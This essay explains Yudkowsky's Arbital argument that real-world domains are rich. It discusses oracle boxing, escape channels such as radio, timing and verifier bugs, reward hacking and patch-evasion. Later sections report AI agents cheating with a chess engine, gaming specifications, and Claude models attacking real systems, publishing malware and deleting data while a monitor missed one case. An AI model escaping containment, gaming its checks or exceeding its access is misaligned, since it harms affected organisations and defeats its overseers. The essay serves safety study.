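# Arbital's argument that almost all real-world domains are rich

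## What is a rich domain, and what does the article claim?

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* is a short, unfinished article on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. It is about how many ways an agent can get something done in the real world, and what that means for people who hope to keep a very capable AI safe by working out beforehand everything it could do. Arbital's page index lists the author as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and one of the earliest writers on the risks of AI that surpasses human intelligence.

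Arbital was a website for explanations, which its founders hoped would succeed Wikipedia. Yudkowsky designed it, and his co-founder wrote the code. According to the co-founder's *Arbital postmortem*, they began work in January 2015 and opened a private version to MIRI at the end of that year, with AI safety as the main subject. The project ended in 2017. In February 2025 the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong moved the public pages to its own site, as it announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. The article is undated. It cannot be older than Arbital, and it probably dates from 2015, since Yudkowsky posted the companion page it most depends on in July of that year. He marked the article "Work in progress" and never finished it. It ends with notes for passages he did not write, on a pebble's pull on the Moon, an "Omni Test" and a story called "That Alien Message".

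### Rich domains and logical games

In AI research, a domain is a class of problems for a program to solve, such as playing Go or driving a car. An option is any course of action open to an agent, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Each domain has customary options, such as placing stones in Go, or steering, accelerating and braking in driving, but in reality there are others. Arbital's *Real-world domain* gives the examples of pulling funny faces to distract a chess opponent, and solving a driving problem by earning a salary and paying for an Uber.

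Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. First, its option space (the set of all options an agent can search) is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies in it. Second, people cannot easily use the domain's known mechanics to set absolute limits on what can happen there, or on which goals an agent could reach. A domain that fails either condition is narrow.

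Indisputably narrow domains are hard to find in the physical world, so Yudkowsky uses imaginary ones in *Logical game*. A logical game is a game treated as if its rules were the only laws of physics and nothing existed outside it. In logical chess, only the board and two disembodied players exist, and the players can do nothing except make legal moves.

Logical tic-tac-toe is the clearest case of a domain that is not rich. Two players can fill nine squares in 9! = 362,880 different orders, but play stops when someone completes a line, so there are only 255,168 distinct games. A computer can run through all of them in moments. A person who has learned the basic strategy never loses, even against a perfect opponent.

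Logical chess is far bigger. The mathematician Claude Shannon made the standard estimate in 1950. He assumed that a typical game lasts 40 moves on each side, with about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black. That gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, games, which is too many to search one by one. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

Yet Yudkowsky states flatly that logical chess is not a rich domain. Chess would qualify if size alone were enough, so his claim must rest on the second condition. The rules of chess set limits that hold however well anyone plays. A bishop can never reach a square of the other colour, and a player with only a king cannot deliver checkmate. Nothing on the board can affect anything outside it, because in a logical game nothing exists outside the board.

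This explanation has a gap. The second condition also covers limits on which goals an agent could reach, and whether White can force a win from the opening position is hard to determine from the rules of chess. Richness comes in degrees, though, and Yudkowsky's notes on the concept place logical chess near the narrow end of a scale that starts with logical tic-tac-toe and runs through logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the Internet to the real world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks as richer than logical Go, which suggests that for safety, the size of a game matters less than whether its players and board are physical.

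### Twelve ways to win at chess

Once the game takes place in a room, the options multiply. Yudkowsky's article consists mostly of a list of twelve.

Seven of them act on the opponent. The player can choose a move that is especially likely to fool this particular person, annoy them, try to cause a lapse of memory, bribe them with candy or with the promise of wins in future games, drug them, or shoot them. The first is the most instructive because it is an ordinary legal move. A player in logical chess could make it too, but would have no reason to prefer it, because its advantage depends on human psychology, which is not part of the rules of chess.

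The player can switch pieces while the opponent looks away, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated.

The eleventh acts on hardware and makes sense only if the player is a machine. The AI forces some badly designed circuits to behave as a radio, gets onto a nearby wireless network, and builds a smarter agent on the Internet. That agent invents molecular nanotechnology and rearranges the universe to look as if the AI had won. This is much more speculative than the candy example, and the article doesn't argue that it is feasible.

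The twelfth option is to abandon the game and find an entirely different way to serve the purpose that winning was meant to serve. With this entry, Yudkowsky more or less concedes that his list has no end.

All twelve illustrate the reason he gives for his thesis, that most things in the real world are entangled with many other real things. A chess opponent, for example, has a body that drugs affect and a liking for sweets, and both bear on who wins even though the rules of chess don't mention them. The strong version of the thesis is that almost all real-world problems occupy rich domains, and the weaker version is that they could, as far as anyone knows. The weaker version is much easier to defend because it requires only that nobody can rule out a dangerous option, not proof that one exists.

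### From the title to a probability

Yudkowsky noticed that "almost all" and "might be" are too vague to test, and he replaced them with a claim about agents. The claim relies on a term defined in the companion page, *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015). An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds and cannot sharply predict what it can and cannot do.

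Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain and the observer. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine every move it might play. The same novice can easily contain it in the wider world, knowing that it will not reach out and upset the table. An agent can therefore be uncontainable for some people even in a domain that Yudkowsky counts as narrow, so richness and uncontainability are separate ideas, even if richness tends to contribute to uncontainability.

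Uncontainability usually comes from superior intelligence. Anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But an AI that is less capable than people overall might also surprise them if it searches a part of a rich domain that they handle badly. Yudkowsky interprets most anecdotes about surprising algorithms this way.

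He also defines a stronger grade, strong uncontainability, in which an agent knows facts that people lack and uses them to form strategies that people would not recognise as workable even if they saw them in advance. His example is an eleventh-century household that wants to cool its home. Its members would understand a scheme to run river water over the surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them because they do not know the physics behind it.

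The Arbital article's operational claim is that people should assign at least a 1/3 probability to being unable to contain any given superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task) if its options are more complicated than those of a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability Oracle".

The operational claim is in one respect much weaker than the title. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people could contain a certain superintelligence. The engineer disagrees with the title, at least as most readers would take it, but accepts the operational claim, since the remaining 40 per cent is more than a third. The claim is also about what people should believe given their ignorance, and it doesn't imply that an uncontainable agent will do harm, because an agent can surprise people and still have the same goals as its makers.

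Yudkowsky does not derive the figure either. The article does not explain why it should be 1/3 and not 1/10 or 9/10, and the twelve ways to win at chess do not yield a number. The figure is best read as a statement of how confident he was willing to be in public. The exact value may not matter much in practice. A designer who would refuse to switch on a machine with a one in a thousand chance of escaping the safety analysis would refuse at 1/50 as well as at 1/3. But the designer needs some reason to think that the true figure is not one in a million, and the only reason the article offers is its general point about entanglement.

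In another respect the claim is bolder than the title. It covers *every* superintelligence above the threshold, and the threshold is extraordinarily low.

### The oracle at the threshold

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most ordinary mathematics. The provability oracle combines the two. Arbital describes it in a rough dialogue in which Alice keeps removing options from an AI until her friend Bob stops objecting.

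Bob first argues that an oracle is safe only to the extent that its makers can give it the stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to formalise. Alice then asks instead for a design that stays safe even if its goals turn out wrong and the machine turns against its makers. The rest of the conversation is about that case.

She begins with a computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and only a radio link to send answers home. Bob replies that people aren't clever enough to consider every strategy that something vastly smarter might find. He suggests one that relies on the radio waves leaving the chamber, which depend on the flow of electrons in the computer's transistors.

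Alice then puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the layers or the hardware, so that it cannot connect anything it controls with those radio waves. Bob replies that the AI could manipulate the person at the other end of the link. Alice says she will not tell the AI that people exist, but Bob thinks it may deduce a great deal from its own code.

Next Alice cuts the answer down to a few bits. Bob points out that the timing of the answer can also carry a message. Alice proposes to control the timing, and Bob asks what anyone could do with so little output. She would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world safely past the arrival of advanced AI. Bob doesn't trust even this one-bit answer. Alice argues that the AI can't coordinate with AIs that people will build later. Bob says that it can and that "we have proof thereof", presumably meaning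 theorems about programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. If the AI's goals are wrong, its choice of policy could help bring about a future that a hostile AI controls.

In Alice's final design, the provability oracle, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI writes a proof of it from the ZF axioms. The proof goes to a verifier, which outputs 1 or 0 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that the complete system might work.

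Yudkowsky concedes this case, even though the policy question also produced one bit, because here the AI's answer is checked. When the AI picks a policy, people can rely only on its goals. When a sound verifier reports a 1, a valid proof exists whatever the AI wanted. The AI can still withhold a proof it could have found, so people learn very little from a 0. "More complicated" in the operational claim therefore cannot just mean more bits. In his notes to the article, Yudkowsky says the general difficulty is that designers have to restrict an oracle so drastically that its domain becomes narrow from its own point of view, and they have to know this well enough to proceed.

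Bob concedes that the oracle is safe but complains that it is now useless. Alice says they could ask it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is provable in ZF. Bob asks how that would save the world. Alice thinks the oracle could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob answers that some fields might advance by decades, but MIRI's own work would advance by only a week or a month, because most of it is thinking up theorems rather than proving them. Alice suggests letting the oracle propose theorems too. Bob replies that this would give it a rich output channel again, and with it a way to smuggle a deadly trick into the design of future AIs.

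### Alice's question, answered

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed with two independent tools that it proves exactly the statement in Lean's standard library, and run the proof through several separate checkers.

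This partly resembles Alice's machine, in that people fixed the theorem in advance, an AI helped produce a proof too long for anyone to read, and software checked it. (Lean's logic is not ZF, but that does not affect Bob's complaint.) The rest is different, because Claude worked with Alpöge over weeks and proposed central ideas, and the whole proof is public. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) provides a 265-page working guide to the proof and reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the code in about 76,000 lines. The episode does not test whether Alice's restrictions would hold, because nobody imposed them.

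It does show that Bob's concession assumes the verifier is sound. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that a spate of errors turned up in Lean's core and in other proof checkers. Some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit such an error instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unasked. Still, Alice's design leaves that option open, and the Lean community took the possibility seriously enough to run its checks on an inert copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original can't reach.

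Bob's question to Alice about usefulness still applies. Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true does not make advanced AI safer, and mathematicians want the proof for its ideas, which the oracle setup would have destroyed with thermite. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who was alarmed by the ability behind the result. He expects the methods to carry over to anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI.

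Bob went too far in claiming that people in his field hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want proved. That may have been true of MIRI's research, but it is not true of software security. Two of the checkers that passed the Riemann proof, `con-leche` and `con-ron`, come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof. People could write that theorem down in advance, so even a bare "yes" to it is useful.

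## Why would a list of an AI's options miss the ones that matter?

Alice's provability oracle is unusual because people know everything it can tell them, which is a 1 or a 0. With most AI systems, a designer might instead write down everything the AI could do, check each item for harm, and conclude from a clean list that the AI is safe. Arbital's case against that inference is scattered over several short pages, and Yudkowsky never set it out in steps. Assembled, it goes roughly as follows:

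1. Things in the real world affect one another, so there are many ways to accomplish almost any task.
2. People think of only some of those ways.
3. A capable AI searches through more of them, or through different ones, and picks whichever scores highest on its goal.
4. So the fact that nothing on people's list is harmful does not show that the AI is safe.

The first premise comes from *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, which gives twelve ways to win at chess. The premise needs qualifying, because an agent can use only the effects it can control. The pebble in Arbital's unfinished notes does pull on the Moon, but an AI presumably can't isolate and steer so small an effect, so it can't use the pebble to do anything there.

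The second premise draws on Yudkowsky's page on cognitive uncontainability and on Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, which tries to explain why people overlook the options they do. The third premise combines the uncontainability page's claim that an AI may search where people don't with the claim in Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* that it picks options by score.

An incomplete list is worse here than in most engineering because the AI picks options by score. If a bridge engineer overlooks a way for the bridge to fail, the wind isn't searching for it, but an AI that searches for high scores will tend to find exactly the overlooked options that score well. The notes to *Rich domain* therefore tell designers to assume an intelligence that could exploit the tiniest loophole in their reasoning.

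The conclusion is only that a list with no dangerous options is poor evidence that an AI is safe. The AI may still be safe.

### Why people leave options out

A large option space is enough to make any list incomplete. *Missing the weird alternative* adds that the gaps probably follow a pattern. Someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't consider dynamite, because people mostly search for plans they would like. That habit saves time with jars, but it misleads someone who asks what an AI would do if its only goal were to produce smiles. They think of making people happy, but not of turning all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces, which would produce far more smiles. That plan is repugnant, and it is also weird because it breaks a generalisation people rely on without noticing, that hardly any everyday problem has a solution involving tiny molecular things.

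Arbital raises the objection that people can evidently search for plans they dislike, since chess players regularly find their opponents' best moves, which are the moves they least want to see. It suggests that chess players do this by deliberately taking the opponent's point of view, and that someone with warm feelings about an AI design may skip this step. Even people who do take the AI's point of view may imagine only familiar motives, such as hatred, because their ancestors never dealt with anything that had a goal as strange as making molecular smiley faces.

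A designer can also make the simpler mistake of comparing an option only with doing nothing. For example, they might notice that making people happy produces more smiles than doing nothing, and conclude that an AI built to maximise smiles will make people happy. That follows only if no other option produces even more smiles. Yudkowsky's impression was that people who made this error had never searched for alternatives.

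This explanation is armchair psychology by the page's own description, and the page calls its historical cases "alleged" and cites no experiments. But if the explanation is even partly right, a list of options is a biased sample, because people leave out repugnant options more often than pleasant ones. The harmlessness of the listed options is then little evidence about the rest.

### The unforeseen maximum

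*Unforeseen maximum* states the problem in symbols. Let U be the score that the designer gives the AI to maximise, and let V be the designer's own standard of what is good. The designer considers a set of options, Π_N, and works out that π_1 has the highest expected score on U among them. The designer also expects π_1 to be good by V, so building an AI that maximises U looks like an excellent idea.

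But the AI searches a larger set, Π_M. It contains π_1, and it also contains an option π_0 that the designer never considered, for which

E[U | π_0] > E[U | π_1].

E[U | π] means the expected score on U if the AI carries out π. A maximiser will prefer π_0 to π_1, which is a problem if π_0 is much worse than π_1 by the standard V.

Richness explains only why Π_M would contain options that are missing from Π_N. If all the extra options scored lower than π_1, the AI would pass over them. If the best of them were also good by V, the designer would be pleasantly surprised. An unforeseen maximum also requires that one of the extra options scores highest and that it is bad by V.

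Arbital expects the option that maximizes U to be bad by the standard of V, mainly because U is usually simple and V is not. A short formula can't include everything people care about, and whatever it leaves out can take extreme values when the formula is maximized. Hoping that the option that maximizes a simple U will also maximize V is like hoping to find a 1,000-byte program that prints something close to the text of *Hamlet*.

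The worked example involves Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who was then a director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. At the 2009 Singularity Summit he gave a talk on "compression progress", a theory he had laid out in the preprint *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008). In the theory, an agent stores everything it observes and keeps trying to encode that record in fewer bits. Whenever it finds a shorter encoding, it gets a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. Newton's law of gravity shortens the record of every falling apple, so an agent that discovered it would get a large reward. Schmidhuber thinks the same drive explains art, music and jokes.

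He had considered degenerate options, such as sitting in the dark, where everything is predictable, or staring at a screen of white noise, which nobody can compress. Neither would earn the agent any reward, because it could make no further progress.

In the questions after the talk, Yudkowsky proposed an option that falls between these two. The AI could build a device that encrypts long, regular strings of digits, shows the AI the encrypted versions, and later reveals the key. Suppose the original string is a million 1s and the key is 256 bits long. Until the key arrives, the encrypted string looks like noise and takes about a million bits to store. Afterwards the AI can replace it with the key and a brief instruction, saving nearly all of those bits. The device then chooses a new key and starts again. Scientific discoveries also save bits, but they are hard to make and nobody can produce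 them on a schedule.

In the schema, U is the gain in compression, π_1 is doing science and making art, and π_0 is building the encryption device. Building the device scores much higher on U but is worthless by any ordinary standard.

Yudkowsky (2016) retold the story in a Stanford talk, *AI Alignment*, saying that Schmidhuber had offered compression as the only goal an AI would need. Both accounts come from the critic's side, and Schmidhuber's preprint is more cautious. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, with curiosity as a built-in aid, and he says he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity might do harm. The counterexample is decisive against compression progress as an AI's sole goal, but it has less force against a curiosity bonus that serves other goals, though an agent whose other rewards were rare might still come to favour the device.

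Yudkowsky was not the only person to see a difficulty. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits someone called Rayhawk with the point that some things are "interesting" by Schmidhuber's definition but not to people. The word "pseudorandomness" in the title suggests a similar counterexample, since well-encrypted text is pseudorandom, meaning that it looks random to anyone without the key.

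### Banning the bad option

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why forbidding π_0 tends to make the AI choose a similar option instead. Similar options usually score well for the same reasons π_0 did. Penalizing π_0 leaves all the other scores unchanged, so the new top-scoring option is often the nearest variant that the wording of the ban doesn't cover. For example, if Schmidhuber's AI is forbidden to encrypt strings of 1s, it can encrypt the digits of pi instead.

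Arbital's own example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, and its programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine. They ban the known drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. After further bans, it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then advertising heroin for voluntary use. Once it is too capable for anyone to edit its goal, it finds that it could alter brains to produce their own opiates.

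The story is fiction, but it shows why richness matters. In logical tic-tac-toe, a programmer can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square does the same job, because there are only eight others to check. A programmer who forbids "administer heroin" can't check every similar action, because the real world allows too many of them.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests treating bans as examples from which the AI should learn. A cleaning robot that has been told not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, should infer that it shouldn't break any vases. This helps when the rule people want is also the simplest one that fits the examples, but one commenter there points out that it may not be. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest rule that explains all its rewards may be "get the button pressed", which would be a terrible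 rule for it to learn.

### How much could a list miss?

Arbital gives no numbers for this, so I invented the ones in the following example to show how the sizes of the two sets matter.

Suppose an AI has M options and its designers have listed N of them. If every option is equally likely to be the best, the chance that the list omits the best one is 1 − N/M. With 200 options listed out of 10,000, that chance is 98 per cent.

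This is unfair to the designers, who presumably know something about their field and list promising options first. So suppose instead that each listed option is w times as likely to be the best as each unlisted one. The chance that the best option is unlisted becomes

(M − N) / (M − N + wN).

| How much likelier each listed option is to be best (w) | Chance that the best option is unlisted |
|---|---|
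| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 931 | 5% |
| about 49,000 | 0.1% |

Expertise helps, but it has to be extraordinary to make up for a short list. In logical tic-tac-toe, people can list every option, so N equals M and the chance of missing one that matters is zero.

The example doesn't establish whether the unlisted winner is harmful. If only one such winner in a hundred were harmful, the danger at w = 10 would be about 0.8 per cent, far below 83. Designers' bias towards listing pleasant options is a reason to expect a higher share of unlisted winners to be harmful than if they listed options at random, but nobody has measured that share.

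M is also unknown in a rich domain, and it depends on how people count. Bribing a chess opponent with candy could count as one option, or as a separate option for each kind of candy. Designers can cover many options by listing categories instead of individual plans, as long as they judge every member of a category correctly.

### Options that people see and misjudge

People may not recognise an important option even when it is on their list. An eleventh-century household shown a sketch of an air conditioner could add "build the thing in the sketch" to its list of ways to cool a house, but would rank it last because it wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature. In an air conditioner, a fluid absorbs heat as it evaporates in coils inside the house. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hot enough to give up that heat outdoors.

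Strong uncontainability is a separate difficulty because people misjudge how well the option π_0 will do on U, even though it is now in Π_N. If they examine only the plans that look as if they would work, they will skip π_0.

They can also get V wrong. From the 1930s, manufacturers filled refrigerators and air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed safe because they don't burn or poison people. The people who built the machines understood how they cooled a room, but chemists didn't realise until the 1970s that these gases destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere.

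*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022), a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal, makes a stronger version of the argument. It repeats that a powerful AI searches parts of the option space that people don't, and adds that the AI's outputs take effect through the real world, a huge domain that people don't fully know. People therefore can't tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. In the Arbital version, designers fail because they have to anticipate every plan, whereas in this version they can't check even a single plan that the AI gives them.

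This isn't true of all outputs, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as it was with the Riemann hypothesis. But Lean established only that the theorem was true, not what people would do with it. No comparable checker exists for a plan that works through markets, viruses or human psychology. The AI could explain the missing facts, much as a visitor from the present could teach the medieval household about pressure, but that helps only if people can test the explanation or have reason to trust it.

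### Goals that nobody wrote down

Smiles and compression are crude goals, and some readers thought Yudkowsky was attacking designs nobody would build. In the comments on *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Paul (probably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) wrote that maximising an explicit goal minus a list of bad solutions "looks totally doomed", which he saw as a reason to build a different kind of system. Yudkowsky replied that he and Paul might disagree about whether advanced AIs will end up maximising something over a rich space whatever their designers intend.

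Language models gave this objection much more weight. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) grants that MIRI never expected AI to be incapable of understanding human values. The dispute is instead over producing a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones, which MIRI had described as hard because human values are complicated. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, already gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, even when their literal words allowed something else. Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Such a model would immediately reject molecular smiley faces as a good outcome. Barnett claimed only that GPT-4 could openly identify good outcomes, not that it cared about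 them.

A year later Barnett regretted some careless wording but stood by the point. By his account, people writing about AI safety around 2015 expected developers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would then pursue to a destructive extreme. But language models usually follow instructions as people intend them. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that current AIs have to grasp concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early in their development, which makes those concepts more likely to shape the AIs' motivations.

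Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also challenge the idea that patching fails. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. In the heroin story, by contrast, each fix only moves the problem elsewhere. Yudkowsky's answer, in the Stanford talk, is that tests cover only the options an AI can find at the time. He compares a more capable AI to a second barrel of coloured balls, which you can't learn anything about by sampling the first. Barnett and colleagues object that such theories can fit any amount of good behaviour. They have a point, since the models' options grew enormously between GPT-1 and GPT-5 and the fixes mostly kept up. That doesn't mean fixes will keep up with systems that people can no longer check.

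*Unforeseen maximum* already argued that a large, complicated goal that an AI has learned can also have its maximum somewhere nobody foresaw, especially after the AI becomes more capable. This can happen because a model learns to judge plans from examples that people supply, so it is most reliable on the kinds of plans people think of. Suppose the model badly overrates one plan in 100,000. Someone who tests it on a few dozen plans will almost certainly conclude that it is excellent. But an AI that uses it to score ten million plans will find about a hundred that are badly overrated, and because the AI picks the plan with the highest score, those hundred are more likely to be chosen than they should be.

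How much this matters depends on how hard something searches for ways to win the judge's approval. Asking a model for its opinion of one plan involves little of this search, while training another AI for millions of rounds to win the model's approval involves a great deal. Barnett's evidence in 2023 was mostly of the first kind. Barnett and colleagues do accept that two faults of current models are real and concerning: sycophancy, where a model flatters its users, and reward hacking, where it earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Sycophancy fits the pattern well because people tend to rate answers that agree with them highly, so a model trained on those ratings can score well by agreeing when it shouldn't.

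## Have AI systems used options that nobody had listed?

Testers often know about a loophole, and sometimes plant it to see whether a model will use it, so reward hacking doesn't in itself show that people failed to list an option. A case supports Yudkowsky's argument most directly if the option was missing from the testers' list. The more alarming parts of the argument need further evidence, such as an option that relied on a mechanism people didn't know about or took more than human ability to find.

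### The evolved radio

In one of Arbital's ways to win at chess, the AI first forces circuits to act as a radio. The idea probably comes from an experiment in Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio* (2002), since Yudkowsky's notes mention an old case in which an evolutionary algorithm made a radio out of transistors.

Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but Layzell supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination. The algorithm wired up candidate circuits on the real board, scored them, and bred new candidates from the best. The score was

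a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_target is 25 kHz and k is a constant. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples taken over two milliseconds. The formula's long term is largest when the output is steady and on target. The first term rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate, so the algorithm would otherwise have had nothing to build on. When f was 60 Hz or below, only a counted, so that 50 Hz hum from the British mains would not score as oscillation.

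Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently picked up radio waves from computers in the laboratory and amplified them. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and the signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

Layzell had therefore foreseen and excluded one stray signal, but the algorithm found another, much as Arbital's argument about bans would predict. The algorithm succeeded without being clever or having any concept of radio, because the board was a physical object in a room full of equipment. Other circuits in the same line of research relied on the oscilloscope measuring them, and failed when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

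Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect the circuit. Their argument is very close to Yudkowsky's distinction between a logical game and a real one, and predates it by more than a decade.

The successful oscillators come closer to strong uncontainability than the radio does, because Bird and Layzell had trouble working out how the circuits kept time. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected failed to oscillate, and replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. But Bird and Layzell were trying to trace familiar physics through a messy circuit, whereas a medieval household looking at an air conditioner would not know the physics that makes it work.

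### Chess with an engine within reach

*CheatBench* (2026) repeats a chess test that Goodhart Labs devised earlier that year. An AI agent plays an unnamed opponent, which is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. The agent also has access to a chess engine through its computer. The testers count a game as cheating if the agent asks that engine to search for a move.

The original instructions told the agent that the testers wanted to measure its ability to beat the best chess algorithms. In the repeat, *CheatBench* changed that one sentence to say they wanted to measure its ability "with other players". Both models then used the engine much less often, and Anthropic's Fable never used it. Each model played only 20 games under each wording, so Fable's true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

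This real-world case closely matches Arbital's chess example, since players of logical chess have no engine to consult. But it is poor evidence of unlisted options, because the testers had named this option and written a rule to detect it. The effect of the new sentence also supports the critics. *CheatBench* suggests that the original wording set an impossible task and left the agent unsure what people expected of it. If so, some of the cheating came from bad instructions, and better instructions mostly removed it.

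Much recent research on reward hacking has the same limitation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings where they can score highly by doing something unintended. Every model tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for successful answers) raised the rate substantially, and letting them reason for longer raised it slightly. This fits the idea that a system that searches more will find more loopholes. But the researchers built the tasks around unintended actions, so the results mainly measure how readily models use such actions rather than how often they surprise their testers.

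### The ticket that could not be changed

A harmless case is better evidence on this point. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) describes a task from τ2-bench, a set of tests for AI agents, in which the model works for an airline and has to help a distressed customer change a flight. The airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy tickets like the customer's, so the benchmark's expected response was a refusal.

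However, the airline's policy lets every customer change cabin. Opus 4.5 found that it could upgrade the customer first and then move the flights, because the policy allows flight changes in the higher class. The benchmark marked this as a failure because nobody had anticipated it.

The whole domain here was a written policy, and its writers still overlooked a route made of two permitted steps. Combinations are easy to miss because their number grows quickly with each added step. If a policy allows 20 actions, there are 400 possible sequences of two and 8,000 of three, and checking each action separately doesn't cover any of these sequences.

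The customer would pay more but get the flight they wanted, and the model broke no rule. An airline that sells basic economy cheaply because those customers can't change their plans might not like this. Anthropic says that in other contexts, finding a clever way around an intended limit could count as reward hacking.

### The simulation that was connected to the internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the most serious cases. In four incidents, involving seven test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a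 real company and deleted records.

Anyone listing what a capable AI could do on the open internet would include attacks on real companies. The testers had no reason to list them because they believed the setting was closed. In terms of Yudkowsky's definition, they relied on a firm limit that did not hold. This is worse than forgetting an item, because a single false belief about the domain removes a whole class of options from the list.

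Anthropic says it did not anticipate the incidents from its testing before release, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It doesn't consider the incidents a new kind of failure, since it had already seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models. It has since added such exercises, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

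OpenAI has had similar trouble, including a research model that gained limited internet access in September 2026. By November, teams of the company's strongest models were continually testing its containment, according to a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The company was already investing in such tests in August, Campus Technology reported in *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Testing with the strongest models partly answers the worry that a weaker searcher draws up the list of options, at least until the next model is much stronger than the models testing it.

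| Case | Was the option missing from the testers' list? | Did people already know the mechanism? | Did it take more than human ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved radio | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess engine | No | Yes | No |
| Airline ticket | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks on real systems | Yes, because testers thought the setting was closed | Yes | No sign of it |

These cases support the modest claim that people's lists of options are incomplete, even in small domains and against simple searchers. They don't support strong uncontainability, partly because people can only write up the cases they can explain. If a system used a mechanism nobody understood, its testers might notice only a surprisingly good score.

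The reported cases are also biased in the other direction, because people write about surprises and rarely about tests in which the list of options turned out to be complete. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often lists fail.

### Would categories be enough?

All of these options have familiar names once someone has described them. *RH-Detect* (2026) finds that the behaviour in eleven public datasets of reward hacking falls into six categories. In reward tampering, for example, a model alters whatever computes its score. In output style gaming, it adds keywords, formatting or length that graders tend to reward. If new cases keep fitting old categories, people may not need to foresee individual plans, because they can block a whole category.

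The incidents at Anthropic support this objection. Nobody would have had to predict the particular attacks to block them, because "attacks on computer systems" is an obvious category. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. The models in those incidents ran without such safeguards, as is standard in cybersecurity tests.

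But another monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident despite having a suitable category for it, because it accepted the model's claim that the setting was a simulation.

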